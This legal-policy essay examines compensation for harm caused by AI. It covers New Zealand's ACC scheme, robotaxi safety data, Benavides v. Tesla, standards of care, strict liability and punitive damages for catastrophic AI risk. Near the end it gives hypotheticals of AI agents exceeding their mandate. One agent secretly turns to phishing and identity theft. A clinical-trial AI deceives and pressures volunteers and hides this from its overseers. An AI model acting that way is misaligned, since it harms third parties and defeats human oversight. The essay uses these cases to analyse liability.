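Suppose a 14-year-old girl receives sexual messages for weeks and develops a serious anxiety disorder. If a man sent them, ACC covers her because his conduct fits a listed crime, indecent communication with a person under 16. *Mental injury caused by certain listed offences* (Speight, 2017) explains that she doesn't have to prove who he was and that cover doesn't require a conviction. If a companion chatbot produced the same messages without anyone intending it, she probably has no cover.

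She could then sue the chatbot's developer, because the bar applies only to injuries the scheme covers. But she would have to prove carelessness, persuade a court that the developer owed her a duty to avoid causing purely mental harm, and possibly enforce the judgment abroad. She would be worse off than the man's victim in almost every way. The difference would disappear if the man had deliberately set up the chatbot to send the messages, since he would then have committed the act himself.

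She may not know which kind of case she has. If the messages came from an anonymous account, she would have to show that a human had probably written them. Scott Shambaugh had the opposite difficulty when he tried to work out whether an AI agent had written the article attacking him.

Parliament could easily fix this. Section 21 requires the offender to be a person, but it already applies when that person is incapable of criminal intent. Wording like that of California's SB 53, which covers conduct that would be a crime if a human had committed it, would bring the chatbot's victim into the scheme. Cost might be an objection, since ACC reported a deficit of NZ$7.2 billion in 2024 and blamed it partly on court decisions that had widened the scheme, according to the Otago Daily Times' *ACC announces $7.2 billion deficit*. But the scheme already covers this kind of injury, and the change would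 only add a new cause.

A similar gap affects food poisoning. Swallowing bacteria isn't normally an accident under the Act, but it becomes one if it results from another person's criminal act. If the manager of a sandwich factory sends out a batch that she knows has tested positive for salmonella, that is probably a crime, so her customers are covered. If an AI agent running the factory ignores the same test result and no human sees it, the customers probably aren't covered.

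### A missed cancer

The other important human requirement is that ACC covers a "treatment injury" only if the patient was seeking or receiving treatment from a registered health professional, or at the direction of one. Regulations define each profession. Software can't qualify as an acupuncturist, for example, because the *Accident Compensation (Definitions) Regulations 2019* define one as a person who is registered with the profession's council and holds a current practising certificate.

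Suppose a dermatologist uses an AI tool to examine a photograph of a mole. The tool classifies it as harmless, the dermatologist agrees, and a year later it turns out to be a melanoma that has spread. Diagnosis counts as treatment, and so does the failure of a tool used in treatment. The patient has cover if the delay made her cancer worse. She must prove this on the balance of probabilities, according to AustLII's guide *Treatment injury*. She doesn't have to show why the tool failed or that the dermatologist was careless to trust it.

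A second patient photographs the same kind of mole with a phone app that uses the same AI tool. The app gives him the same wrong answer, with the same result. No registered health professional is treating him, so he has no treatment injury. He hasn't had an accident either, because cancer is a disease. He can sue the company behind the app, but he would need to prove negligence.

Whether this breaks parity depends on which human the app is compared with. A doctor's patient would have cover, but someone who had asked an unregistered healer would not. The healer is the better comparison for an app sold as a curiosity. If the company advertises its app as a replacement for a dermatologist, the doctor is the better comparison, and the app's user is worse off because a machine did the doctor's job.

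Clinics that let AI do most of the work fall between these cases. A man with chest pain who asks to see a doctor is seeking treatment from a registered professional, even if an AI receptionist wrongly turns him away. The definition also includes failures to treat in time and the clinic's administrative systems, so ACC would probably cover any injury the delay caused. Cover is less certain if a doctor approved an AI system months ago and it now treats patients without anybody checking, because the patient would have to argue that the treatment was still at the doctor's direction.

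The scheme covers some injuries caused by bad medical advice, whoever gives it. In Ramakrishnan's example, a chatbot tells a user that a poisonous mushroom is safe to eat. A user who ate it would have cover in New Zealand, because swallowing a harmful fungus on a specific occasion is an accident. Someone who takes a dangerous dose of medicine once because an app recommended it is also covered.

### Losses the scheme doesn't cover

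ACC doesn't pay for damage to property, loss of money or damage to reputation. In New Zealand, the timber supplier, the defrauded teacher and the solar company that lost customers because of Google's AI summary would have to rely on ordinary law, with the same difficulties over fault and guilty minds as elsewhere.

A wider scheme would be hard to afford, because there is a limit to how badly one person can be injured but no similar limit on financial loss. A fund that replaced 80% of all money lost through carelessness would also have to cover losses from bad business decisions whenever someone else could be blamed for them.

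### A fund for a single technology

The US Congress created the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, a no-fault fund for injuries caused by vaccines, in 1986, when lawsuits were driving manufacturers out of the market. The program has since paid over $4 billion, according to *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a study of liability for AI agents published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

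The money comes from a tax of 75 cents on each dose for each disease it prevents, so a combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella carries a tax of $2.25. A table lists recognised injuries and how soon after vaccination they must begin. If a patient has a severe allergic reaction within four hours of a tetanus vaccination, for instance, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it. Someone whose injury isn't in the table has to prove that the vaccine caused it.

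Congress capped compensation for pain and suffering at $250,000, set the same amount for a death, and didn't link either figure to inflation. Medical costs and lost earnings have no such cap. The law set a target of 240 days for a first decision, but disputed claims often take years even though claimants don't have to prove fault, mainly because the parties argue about causation.

This design would be hard to copy for AI. Doses of a vaccine are nearly identical and carry similar risks, so a flat tax is reasonable. A flat tax on AI agents would charge the same for one that drafts birthday messages as for one that moves money between bank accounts. A table of injuries also requires years of medical evidence, and developers may replace an AI model before anyone has collected comparable evidence about it.

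### Proposals for self-driving cars and AI agents

Self-driving cars are easier to cover, because their accidents resemble those of ordinary cars. In *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* (2019), the American law professors Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin proposed a fund financed by compulsory contributions from manufacturers. It would compensate people for bodily injuries arising from the operation of highly automated vehicles, without proof of fault or a defect, and would largely replace lawsuits against the manufacturers. They wanted it to start only once such vehicles made up a substantial share of vehicles on the road.

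Under the British approach, the car's insurer pays first and then tries to recover the money from the manufacturer. Abraham and Rabin's plan instead makes manufacturers pay from the start, without anyone having to prove a defect. That is sensible if the manufacturer controls nearly everything about how the car drives, but it is less obviously fair when a careless human driver crashes into a self-driving car that was driving correctly.

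Like the British Act, such a fund would favour people injured by self-driving cars over people injured by ordinary ones. Koch, Borghetti and colleagues accepted in *Response of the European Law Institute to the Public Consultation* that there may be good reasons for this, but wanted lawmakers to explain them. New Zealand's lawmakers have no such preference to explain for road injuries, because both groups claim from the same scheme on the same terms.

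Haykel considers no-fault compensation for harm caused by AI agents in general. Victims would have to show only that the harm occurred and that the fund covers that kind of harm, and companies could predict their costs more easily.

The main practical obstacle is the lack of data on how often agents cause harm and how much that harm costs. Without this data, a fund might charge developers too little to compensate victims, or so much that it discourages useful products. Haykel suggests a federal system for reporting AI incidents, and small pilot schemes. If joining were voluntary, the developers with the safest agents might stay out to avoid paying for harm caused by other developers' agents.

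One suggested pilot would cover unauthorised transactions by AI financial agents above a minimum amount. In February 2025, OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a Washington Post reporter's money on eggs without his permission. A minimum would probably exclude that purchase but could include a £20,000 invoice. The timber supplier might then recover its loss, if the fund protected intended payees as well as account holders.

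But a supplier would still have to prove negligence if a human bookkeeper had misdirected its payment. The pilot would therefore treat people harmed by AI better than people harmed by humans, in the kind of case where other laws treat those harmed by AI worse. This may be tolerable in a short experiment but harder to defend in a permanent scheme.

### Whether no-fault makes people careless

The main objection to these schemes is that a company which can't be sued has less reason to be careful. Haykel warns that AI developers might spend too little on safety if a collective fund pays for the harm they cause.

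Some of the best evidence comes from American motor insurance. From the 1970s, some states adopted no-fault laws, under which injured people claim from their own insurer and can sue the other driver only for more serious injuries. Haykel counts twelve states with such systems today. Because states changed their laws at different times, and many never did, researchers can compare road deaths between them.

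In *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (2004), Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia estimated that the limits on liability in no-fault laws had increased road deaths by about 6%. They used data from all 50 US states and Washington, D.C., for 1970 to 1998. They also found that insurance itself made drivers less careful, so the problem isn't unique to no-fault systems.

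Other researchers disagree about how large the effect is, or whether it exists. Elisabeth Landes estimated in 1982 that the strictest no-fault laws raised fatal accidents by as much as 10% to 15%. David Loughran of the research organisation RAND found no significant effect in 2001. States that adopt no-fault laws may differ from other states in ways that also affect road deaths, and the results depend on how each study adjusts for those differences. A modest increase in deaths seems plausible, but the evidence is inconclusive.

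It is also uncertain how well these findings apply to AI companies. Drivers have a strong reason to be careful even if nobody can sue them, because they could die in a crash. A software developer faces no such danger, so removing liability might affect its behavior more. But a developer is more likely than a driver to calculate what an accident will cost, and will respond if a fund charges it for each one.

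The usual reply to the objection is that levies can be set according to risk. In New Zealand, employers in dangerous industries pay higher rates than those who run offices, and motorcyclists pay an additional levy for safety programmes. A fund for AI could charge developers according to their agents' record of harm, although that record would quickly become outdated as models change.

Haykel also describes two ways to keep some liability alongside a fund. Victims could keep the right to sue for the most serious harms, as in the American motor schemes. Or the fund could pay first, then recover the money from whoever was responsible, as a US oil spill fund does. Recovering the money restores the incentive to be careful, but the fund, like a British motor insurer, would recover nothing for an accident that was nobody's fault.

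New Zealand's levies do little to influence AI developers. If a warehouse robot injures a worker, the employer's levies may rise, but the robot's foreign maker pays no levy for the defect, and the worker can't sue the maker for compensation in New Zealand. The maker might still lose customers or face prosecution under safety laws.

But section 317 bars lawsuits only in New Zealand's courts. If the worker has a valid claim in California, where the maker is based, ACC can require him to pursue it or hand it over to ACC, either way at ACC's expense. ACC could then recover some of what it had paid him. An American court might decline to hear a case about an accident in New Zealand, and ACC would face the usual difficulties of proving negligence or a defect. But ACC can afford expert witnesses better than an injured warehouse worker can, and he would already have his treatment and most of his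 wages while the case went on.

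## Robotaxis and the choice between a human and a machine standard of care

New Zealand pays the same benefits whether a person or a computer was driving, so it rarely has to decide how well a computer ought to drive, but courts that rely on negligence do. Under parity, they would compare the computer with a human driver, which protects victims well as long as the computer drives no better than a human would. Robotaxis (self-driving taxis) may already drive better than humans. If a robotaxi hits someone whom no human driver could have avoided, but whom another company's robotaxi would have avoided, the victim would get nothing under the human comparison.

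### How safe robotaxis are

By the end of June 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. It reports a 95% reduction in crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. These figures include crashes that were somebody else's fault.

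The human figure comes from police records of passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human figure to account for the 32% of injury crashes that, by a federal estimate, are not reported to the police. Without that increase, the human rate would be about 2.6, and the reduction 74%.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, has also compared robotaxis with human drivers. Robotaxi companies must report even trivial collisions to the federal government, so Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, counted only those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They found 64 in almost 50 million driverless Waymo miles, according to Collision Repair Mag, or about 1.3 per million miles. Human drivers had about 4.1 per million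 miles.

IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than human drivers' and its injury crash rate was 81% lower. Its overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there.

Insurance claims are more relevant to compensation, because each one is a request for money. Waymo (2024) and the reinsurer Swiss Re studied claims from 25.3 million driverless miles. According to Human Progress, other people made nine claims for property damage and two for injury, while human drivers would have caused 78 and 26. Both injury claims were still open. Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims even when compared only with newer cars that have modern safety features. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational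 Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on insuring robotaxis, still cites the study.

Crash comparisons between robotaxis and human drivers can mislead in either direction. AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas* notes that about half of all crashes are never reported to the police, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are. Empty cars make robotaxis look safer by comparison. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a study of automated driving systems (ADS), found that about half of driverless crashes involved a car with no passengers to hurt. Among the more serious crashes, 28% of those involving driverless cars injured someone, against 66% of those involving human drivers. Empty cars accounted for about 42% of that gap.

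But they don't explain why Waymo had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Jang also found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle only about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal by definition.

A more serious limitation is that only Waymo publishes enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate. The evidence supports a claim about Waymo in a few mostly warm cities, but provides little information about its competitors. IIHS warned that the current data collection system can't keep track of a large expansion of robotaxis, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026).

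### How injured people have been paid

Most known payments to people hurt by self-driving cars are private settlements. An Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in 2018, and the company settled with the victim's relatives within two weeks for an undisclosed sum.

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a robotaxi owned by the company Cruise, and fled. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then pulled over with her still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise reportedly paid her between $8 million and $12 million.

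She would probably have received far less if an ordinary motorist had dragged her. California then required drivers to carry only $15,000 of insurance for one person's injuries, and has since raised the minimum to $30,000. A robotaxi company must show it can pay $5 million. Someone injured by a robotaxi is therefore usually better off than someone injured by a human driver in terms of the defendant's ability to pay.

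Robotaxi passengers may have a less favourable procedure than pedestrians. Waymo's terms of service, like Uber's, send most disputes with riders to private arbitration, where there is no jury and usually no public ruling. A pedestrian has accepted no terms and can go to court. But passengers with a human driver can also be sent to arbitration. In 2024 a New Jersey appeals court sent a couple there after a crash in an Uber with a human driver, because someone had accepted Uber's terms on the wife's phone. The couple said their daughter had done so while ordering food. A robotaxi passenger should therefore be compared with a passenger in a human-driven taxi booked through an app, since both may have lost the right to a jury.

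### *Benavides v. Tesla*

Responsibility is harder to assign when a person and a machine share control. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot could steer and control the car's speed, but the driver had to watch the road. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. It hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck two people standing beside it, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

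McGee settled with the victims for an undisclosed sum, while Tesla went to trial and blamed him. In August 2025 a federal jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33% (Marquette University Law School, *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, 2025). The victims' lawyers had argued that Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to the roads it was designed for and done more to keep drivers attentive.

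The jury put the victims' losses at $129 million, of which Tesla had to pay about $43 million, according to Michigan Public (2025). The jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had earlier rejected a $60 million settlement, Electrek (2026) reports.

If McGee had been driving an ordinary car, the victims would have had a claim only against him. Few people could pay $129 million, and Florida doesn't require most drivers to insure against injuring others. Because the car had Autopilot, the victims could also sue Tesla, which could certainly pay. But Florida generally makes each party pay only its own share, so Tesla doesn't owe McGee's $86 million share, and the victims have whatever he agreed to pay instead.

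If the car had been a driverless robotaxi, nobody at the wheel could have taken two-thirds of the blame, and the operator might have owed the whole $129 million. This gives carmakers a reason to keep a human formally in charge, even one who has stopped paying attention.

A driver who sues over their own injuries has a much weaker case than a bystander does. Most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver, according to Marquette University Law School. Under the rules in most states, a driver who was 67% to blame would receive nothing.

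The case also shows how hard it can be to get evidence from a manufacturer. According to Michigan Public, Tesla repeatedly denied having crucial data from the crash, and the victims had to hire a forensic expert to find it. Someone hit by an ordinary car seldom needs such an expert.

In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed, and the appeal was still pending in August, more than seven years after the crash (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026). According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the appeals court to throw out the judgment, or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, or about $128 million. The Washington Legal Foundation argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive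 Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment, since the jury mainly blamed the driver.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026) also challenges the verdict on liability. It argues that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot, and that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. It adds that automatic braking for hazards outside the lane, which the victims' side also wanted, could make cars stop for no reason and cause other crashes. On this view, a court should compare a car with other cars of its time. Under Florida law, courts judge a design by what was known when the manufacturer built the product, but victims can propose a reasonable alternative that no competitor was using yet.

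### Three standards for the same crash

When a robotaxi hurts someone, a court could ask whether a reasonable human driver would have avoided the crash, or whether the best comparable machine would have. Or it could apply strict liability and ask only whether the robotaxi caused the harm. The answers often differ:

| What the robotaxi does | Reasonable human | Best comparable machine | Strict liability |
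|---|---|---|---|
| Runs a red light and hits a cyclist | Victim is paid | Victim is paid | Victim is paid |
| Swerves into a cyclist because of a reflection that would fool any current system | Victim is paid | Nothing | Victim is paid |
| Hits a child in the dark whom no human could have seen in time, but a rival's sensors would have detected | Nothing | Victim is paid | Victim is paid |
| Hits a child who runs out too late for any human or machine to stop | Nothing | Nothing | Victim is paid, if the car counts as the cause |

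The second row shows that the machine standard can be more lenient than the human one. Every manufacturer's version of a new technology can have the same weaknesses, and a court that compared a machine only with other machines would excuse them. The European experts' finding 19, which switches to the machine standard once machines outperform people, could therefore leave the cyclist worse off than someone harmed by a human driver. To guarantee parity, a court would have to apply both standards and let the victim win under either.

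The machine standard is also expensive to apply. The parents of the child in the third row would need an expert to show what a rival's car would have done, and the rival may regard that information as a trade secret. If "best" is taken literally, any other company would be at fault for a crash that the leader's car would have avoided. A court might instead ask what a competent system of the same generation would have done.

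A court must apply whichever comparison it chooses to the particular crash, not to the fleet's average. A driver with a perfect 30-year record still has to pay after running one red light. If a robotaxi company could defeat the claim of the cyclist in the first row by pointing to its low crash rate, no victim of a safer-than-human fleet would win.

The average human crash rate is also the wrong measure of reasonable driving, because it includes crashes by drunk and exhausted drivers. Waymo says it can't calculate a comparable rate for sober, attentive drivers, since nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state.

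Strict liability avoids these comparisons, and Britain has adopted a version of it in its insurance law for self-driving cars. In *The Law and Economics of AI Liability*, Buiten, de Streel and Peitz (2022) give the usual justification that whoever runs a dangerous activity creates the risk and profits from it. They add that autonomous systems shift control from owners and users to producers, which may justify giving producers more of the responsibility. But where the law caps strict liability, a badly injured victim may also need a negligence claim to recover losses above the cap.

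### Raising the standard for humans too

In *The Reasonable Robot* (2020), the law professor Ryan Abbott proposes using both comparisons in turn. He argues that the law should not favour people over machines, or machines over people, when they do the same job, so a court should begin by judging a robotaxi as it would judge a human driver. A human driver would have to pay for a crash only if careless. Holding the manufacturer strictly liable for the same crash makes the robotaxi more expensive to use, even if it is safer.

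The second step reverses the comparison and judges people against AI. In a passage Ramakrishnan quotes, Abbott writes that once AI is safer than people and can practically replace them, "AI should set the baseline for the new standard of care." Suppose a woman is driving herself home in 2045, when robotaxis are cheap and available everywhere. A child runs into the road, and she brakes as fast as any alert person could but still hits him. A robotaxi would have stopped in time. The child would have no claim against her today, but he would have one under Abbott's later standard.

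This keeps the two kinds of victim equal at every stage, whereas finding 19 raises the standard only for machines. English law already expects a learner to drive as well as an experienced motorist, and the woman could have taken a robotaxi. Both facts weaken the objection that this approach blames people for failing to do something no human can do. The objection is much stronger in places that robotaxis don't serve, or for people who can't afford them. Much therefore depends on how courts interpret the condition that replacing people must be practical.

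### The baseline problem

Ramakrishnan doubts that either comparison can work for AI in general, partly because the comparison can become circular. Suppose that nearly all competent doctors use the same AI model to diagnose an illness. The model misses a case, and the patient sues its developer. A court that compared the model with competent doctors would find that it makes no more mistakes than they do, because they now repeat the model's mistakes. The patient would have to sue her own doctor, who could reply that any colleague would have trusted the model too.

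The human standard isn't circular for driving yet, because people still drive most cars without such systems. If that changes, courts could avoid circularity by continuing to use the human crash rate from, say, 2025, but that standard would look more and more lenient as the machines improved.

The other difficulty is that a general-purpose agent may do a job that no human has ever done. Ramakrishnan imagines an AI assistant that runs an entire house, malfunctions and burns it down. In another example, someone asks a coding agent to build a replacement for TikTok, and the site it puts online contains illicit pornographic material that the agent made up. In both cases, a court would have no group of humans whose error rate it could use.

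Comparing the agent with other agents raises just as many questions. The comparison group might include only models with the same design, only those using the same amount of computing power, or any model doing similar work. A court would also have to decide whether to compare the models alone or together with the software built around them. Another company may have written that software, and it is hard to see why its work should set the standard for the model's developer. Ramakrishnan would have courts ask whether the developer behaved reasonably rather than whether the model did.

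These objections are strongest against comparing error rates. A court doesn't need statistics on housekeepers to conclude that a careful one wouldn't leave a heater against a curtain. But Ramakrishnan also points out that a model may produce a diagnosis without any reasoning that people can follow. Since careful doctors also miss tumours, a wrong answer alone doesn't show that the model fell below their standard. The human comparison therefore works when the mistake is plain, as with running a red light or the timber supplier's misdirected payment, but it works much less well for difficult judgements that even experts get wrong.

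### Whether strict liability delays safer cars

The business groups supporting Tesla call large awards against manufacturers an "innovation tax" that keeps safer products off the market. A hypothetical example shows when strict liability could have that effect.

Suppose human drivers cause 4 injuries per million miles. Half of the victims receive compensation, and the other half can't prove fault or can't find anyone able to pay. Robotaxis cause 1 injury per million miles, and every victim receives compensation under strict liability. Each injury costs $50,000.

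Human drivers then pay for 2 injuries per million miles, which comes to $100,000, or 10 cents a mile. Robotaxi operators pay for 1 injury per million miles, which comes to $50,000, or 5 cents a mile, so they pay half as much even though the law is stricter with them.

More generally, let *h* be the number of injuries that human drivers cause per million miles, *r* the number that robotaxis cause, and *c* the share of human drivers' victims who receive compensation. If each injury costs the same, strict liability burdens robotaxis more than existing law burdens human drivers only if *r* is greater than *c* × *h*. When *c* is one half, the break-even point is half the human rate, or 2 injuries per million miles in this example. A robotaxi that caused 3 would still be safer than a human driver but would pay 15 cents a mile, so the businesses' objection has some merit in that case.

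Waymo appears to be well below the break-even point. Its rate of injury crashes is about 18% of the human rate. If injuries follow the same pattern, Waymo would pay more per mile under strict liability than human drivers pay only if fewer than 18% of the human drivers' victims received compensation.

But a robotaxi company will also compare strict liability with the rule it would face under parity. If only half of its victims received compensation, as with human drivers, it would pay 2.5 cents a mile instead of 5:

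| Who receives compensation | Human drivers pay | Robotaxis pay | Robotaxis' advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of all victims | 10 cents | 2.5 cents | 7.5 cents |
| Half of human drivers' victims, all robotaxi victims | 10 cents | 5 cents | 5 cents |
| All victims | 20 cents | 5 cents | 15 cents |

Suppose that, apart from liability, a robotaxi costs 6 cents a mile more to run than a car with a human driver. The robotaxi is still cheaper overall under the first rule, but not under the second. Strict liability for robotaxis alone would then delay them, causing 3 additional injuries for every million miles that people continued to drive. Going beyond parity can therefore delay a safer machine even when its liability costs are lower than those of human drivers.

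The third rule gives robotaxis their largest advantage, because human drivers then pay for all the harm they cause. It also treats all victims alike. But it is politically difficult, since motorists would have to pay twice as much for liability.

The calculation also uses the same cost for an injury whoever caused it, but juries may award more against a large company than against a motorist. If each robotaxi injury cost $100,000, robotaxi companies would pay 10 cents a mile and lose their advantage over human drivers under the second rule. One verdict as large as the one against Tesla would cost Waymo about 90 cents for every driverless mile it had driven by June 2026. More than four-fifths of the Tesla verdict was punitive damages, so a legislature worried about delay could limit those damages without reducing any victim's compensation for their losses.

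## Catastrophic harm from frontier AI and the proposals to go beyond parity

Tesla can afford the verdict against it, and a robotaxi company could pay for almost any single crash. A frontier AI model, one of the most capable general-purpose models, might do far more damage, for example by helping terrorists build a biological weapon or shutting down a city's power grid. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil, a law professor, gives the example of an AI company that kills a million people. At $1 million per death, the company would owe $1 trillion, more than any insurance policy would cover.

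### What happens when the company cannot pay

If the company is worth $50 billion, selling everything it owns would cover only 5% of the $1 trillion. A family owed $1 million would receive $50,000, and probably less, because lawyers take a share and secured lenders are paid first. Some developers are worth much more than $50 billion on paper, but a large part of that value is expected future profit, which a catastrophe would wipe out.

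This is the judgment-proof problem, and it affects prevention as well as compensation. Suppose the company knows that releasing its model carries a 0.2% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $2 billion, but the company can lose only its own $50 billion, so its expected loss is $100 million. A $500 million precaution that removed the risk would be well worth its cost to society, but a company that considered only its own finances would reject it.

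Weil adds in *Your AI Breaks It?* that once harm is large enough to bankrupt a company, the company has no financial reason to care how much worse it gets. A company with $50 billion to lose stands to lose the same amount from a design that might cause $60 billion in harm as from one that might cause $1 trillion.

### Why the human comparator is little help

Parity does almost nothing for victims' families if an autonomous AI kills many people and the company responsible can pay only 5% of their losses. If a laboratory worker had killed as many people by deliberately releasing a virus, he could pay practically none of the damages, and his employer might not be liable for a crime so far outside his job. The AI company's victims would already be better off than his. If the comparison is instead with a chemical company that poisons a city and goes bankrupt, both groups of victims are equally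 badly off. The law can satisfy the no-worse-off principle in both cases and leave nearly all the harm uncompensated.

The comparison is also misleading about prevention, because damages are only one of the things that restrain people. Someone with no money can still go to prison, and most people would be horrified to kill anyone. No equivalent punishment exists for a model, and nobody can yet rely on it to have a conscience. The people who build it can face prosecution, but ordinarily only for what they themselves did and knew.

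Thousands of copies of a model can also misunderstand the same instruction within an hour, in hospitals, banks and power companies at once, whereas an employee makes such a mistake in one office. Ordinary liability insurance works for motorists because their crashes are mostly separate events, but mistakes shared by copies of a model are linked.

If a terrorist group attacks a power grid with an AI model's help, the victims will collect little from the group. The Institute for Law & AI therefore recommends strict liability for AI developers, and some deployers, for attacks on critical infrastructure and for harm from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. It argues that the parties best able to protect and compensate victims should be responsible for preventing such harm. The proposal goes well beyond parity, since the victims of a terrorist who learned chemistry from a textbook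 can't normally sue the publisher.

### Making developers strictly liable

Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, argues that courts ask too narrow a question in negligence cases. If a driver in a large SUV hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk, speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a smaller car would have done. Weil expects courts to treat AI developers the same way. They would ask whether a company had carried out the usual safety training and tests, but not whether it should have released such a model at all when nobody knows how to make it reliably safe.

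Strict liability avoids that question. Weil would apply it to frontier AI, as American law already applies it to blasting with explosives. Porcaro (2026) made a similar argument in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, soon after the break-in at Hugging Face.

Weil has also helped design Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which comes close to pure parity. A victim would have to show that the AI's conduct would be a tort if a human had done it, and that neither the user nor any company that had adapted the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. The model's developer would then be liable, however careful it had been. Where a tort requires a state of mind, the court would presume that the AI had it if a human who behaved the same way would have had it, but the developer could try to rebut this.

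In Weil's example, a user tells an agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent secretly turns to phishing and identity theft. This resembles the case of the retired teacher who paid $40,000 for nonexistent goods. The bill would make the developer liable to the victims in either case, as long as the agent's user was innocent, but they could recover their losses only if the developer had enough money to pay.

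In autumn 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is for AI's creators to be liable for what they build. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects this to cause conflict over who pays. Stanciuc reports that Weil warned in October that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". At the end of that month, Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, called for three changes to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks.

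Two proposals in Congress would partly change that. Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. According to Stanciuc, developers would be liable if they had failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. Their liability would therefore still depend on carelessness. But criminal liability might influence executives even when the harm is so large that a further fine would not affect their company's behavior.

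According to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026), Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. It would hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill that the advocacy group wrote for state legislatures, concentrates on disasters. It would make developers of frontier models strictly liable for harm that meets any of these thresholds:

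- at least 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
- property damage of more than $1 billion
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure

Deaths and injuries from separate events within 12 months count together if one developer's models caused them. Counting them together makes sense for a model that kills people one at a time in different hospitals. But the family of the fifth victim wouldn't know for months whether strict liability applied, and if the total stopped at 99, they would have to prove carelessness or a defect.

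The model bill would ease the judgment-proof problem by making every frontier developer that contributed to the harmful model liable for the whole loss. Suppose a company worth $50 billion adapted a model built by a company worth $450 billion. If the adapted model caused $1 trillion in harm, victims could collect up to half of their losses, instead of at most 5% from the smaller company alone. Developers could not use contracts to shift this liability to customers or force victims into arbitration. But they would not have to carry insurance, and no fund would pay the other half.

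### Punitive damages for near misses

Strict liability alone can't make a company pay more than it has. Weil proposes charging companies for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens. When an AI causes limited harm in a way that could easily have been disastrous, the court would add punitive damages for the disaster the company risked.

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part and hides this from its human overseers. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. The court finds that using this system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, which is divided among the participants as punitive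 damages, so each receives $20 million on top of the $100,000.

Such awards could correct the developer's incentives. Suppose that out of every 1,000 failures of a certain kind, 999 cause $10 million of harm each and one causes $1 trillion. If the developer is worth $50 billion, it can't pay for $950 billion of the largest harm. Dividing that amount among the 999 smaller failures adds about $951 million to each award.

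| | Each of the 999 smaller failures | The catastrophe | Average per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm caused | $10 million | $1 trillion | $1.01 billion |
| Developer pays under ordinary damages | $10 million | $50 billion | $60 million |
| Developer pays with punitive damages added | $961 million | $50 billion | $1.01 billion |

Under ordinary damages, the developer expects a failure to cost it $60 million, about 6% of the average harm. The punitive damages raise that expected cost to the full average harm, so the developer has a reason to pay for any precaution worth taking.

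A $50 billion company would run out of money after 52 such awards, so it could not pay all 999. The method works only if the failures are spread over many companies, or if the threat of these awards makes companies prevent most failures.

The proposal also depends on there being enough small failures, which Weil calls "warning shots." Weil accepts that it would fail if they were scarce. If the catastrophe came after only ten warnings, each would have to carry $95 billion in punitive damages, nearly twice what the developer is worth. Weil also concedes that companies might find cheap ways to prevent the small failures without making a catastrophe less likely. For instance, a developer could stop its agents from deceiving trial volunteers without finding out what made them deceptive.

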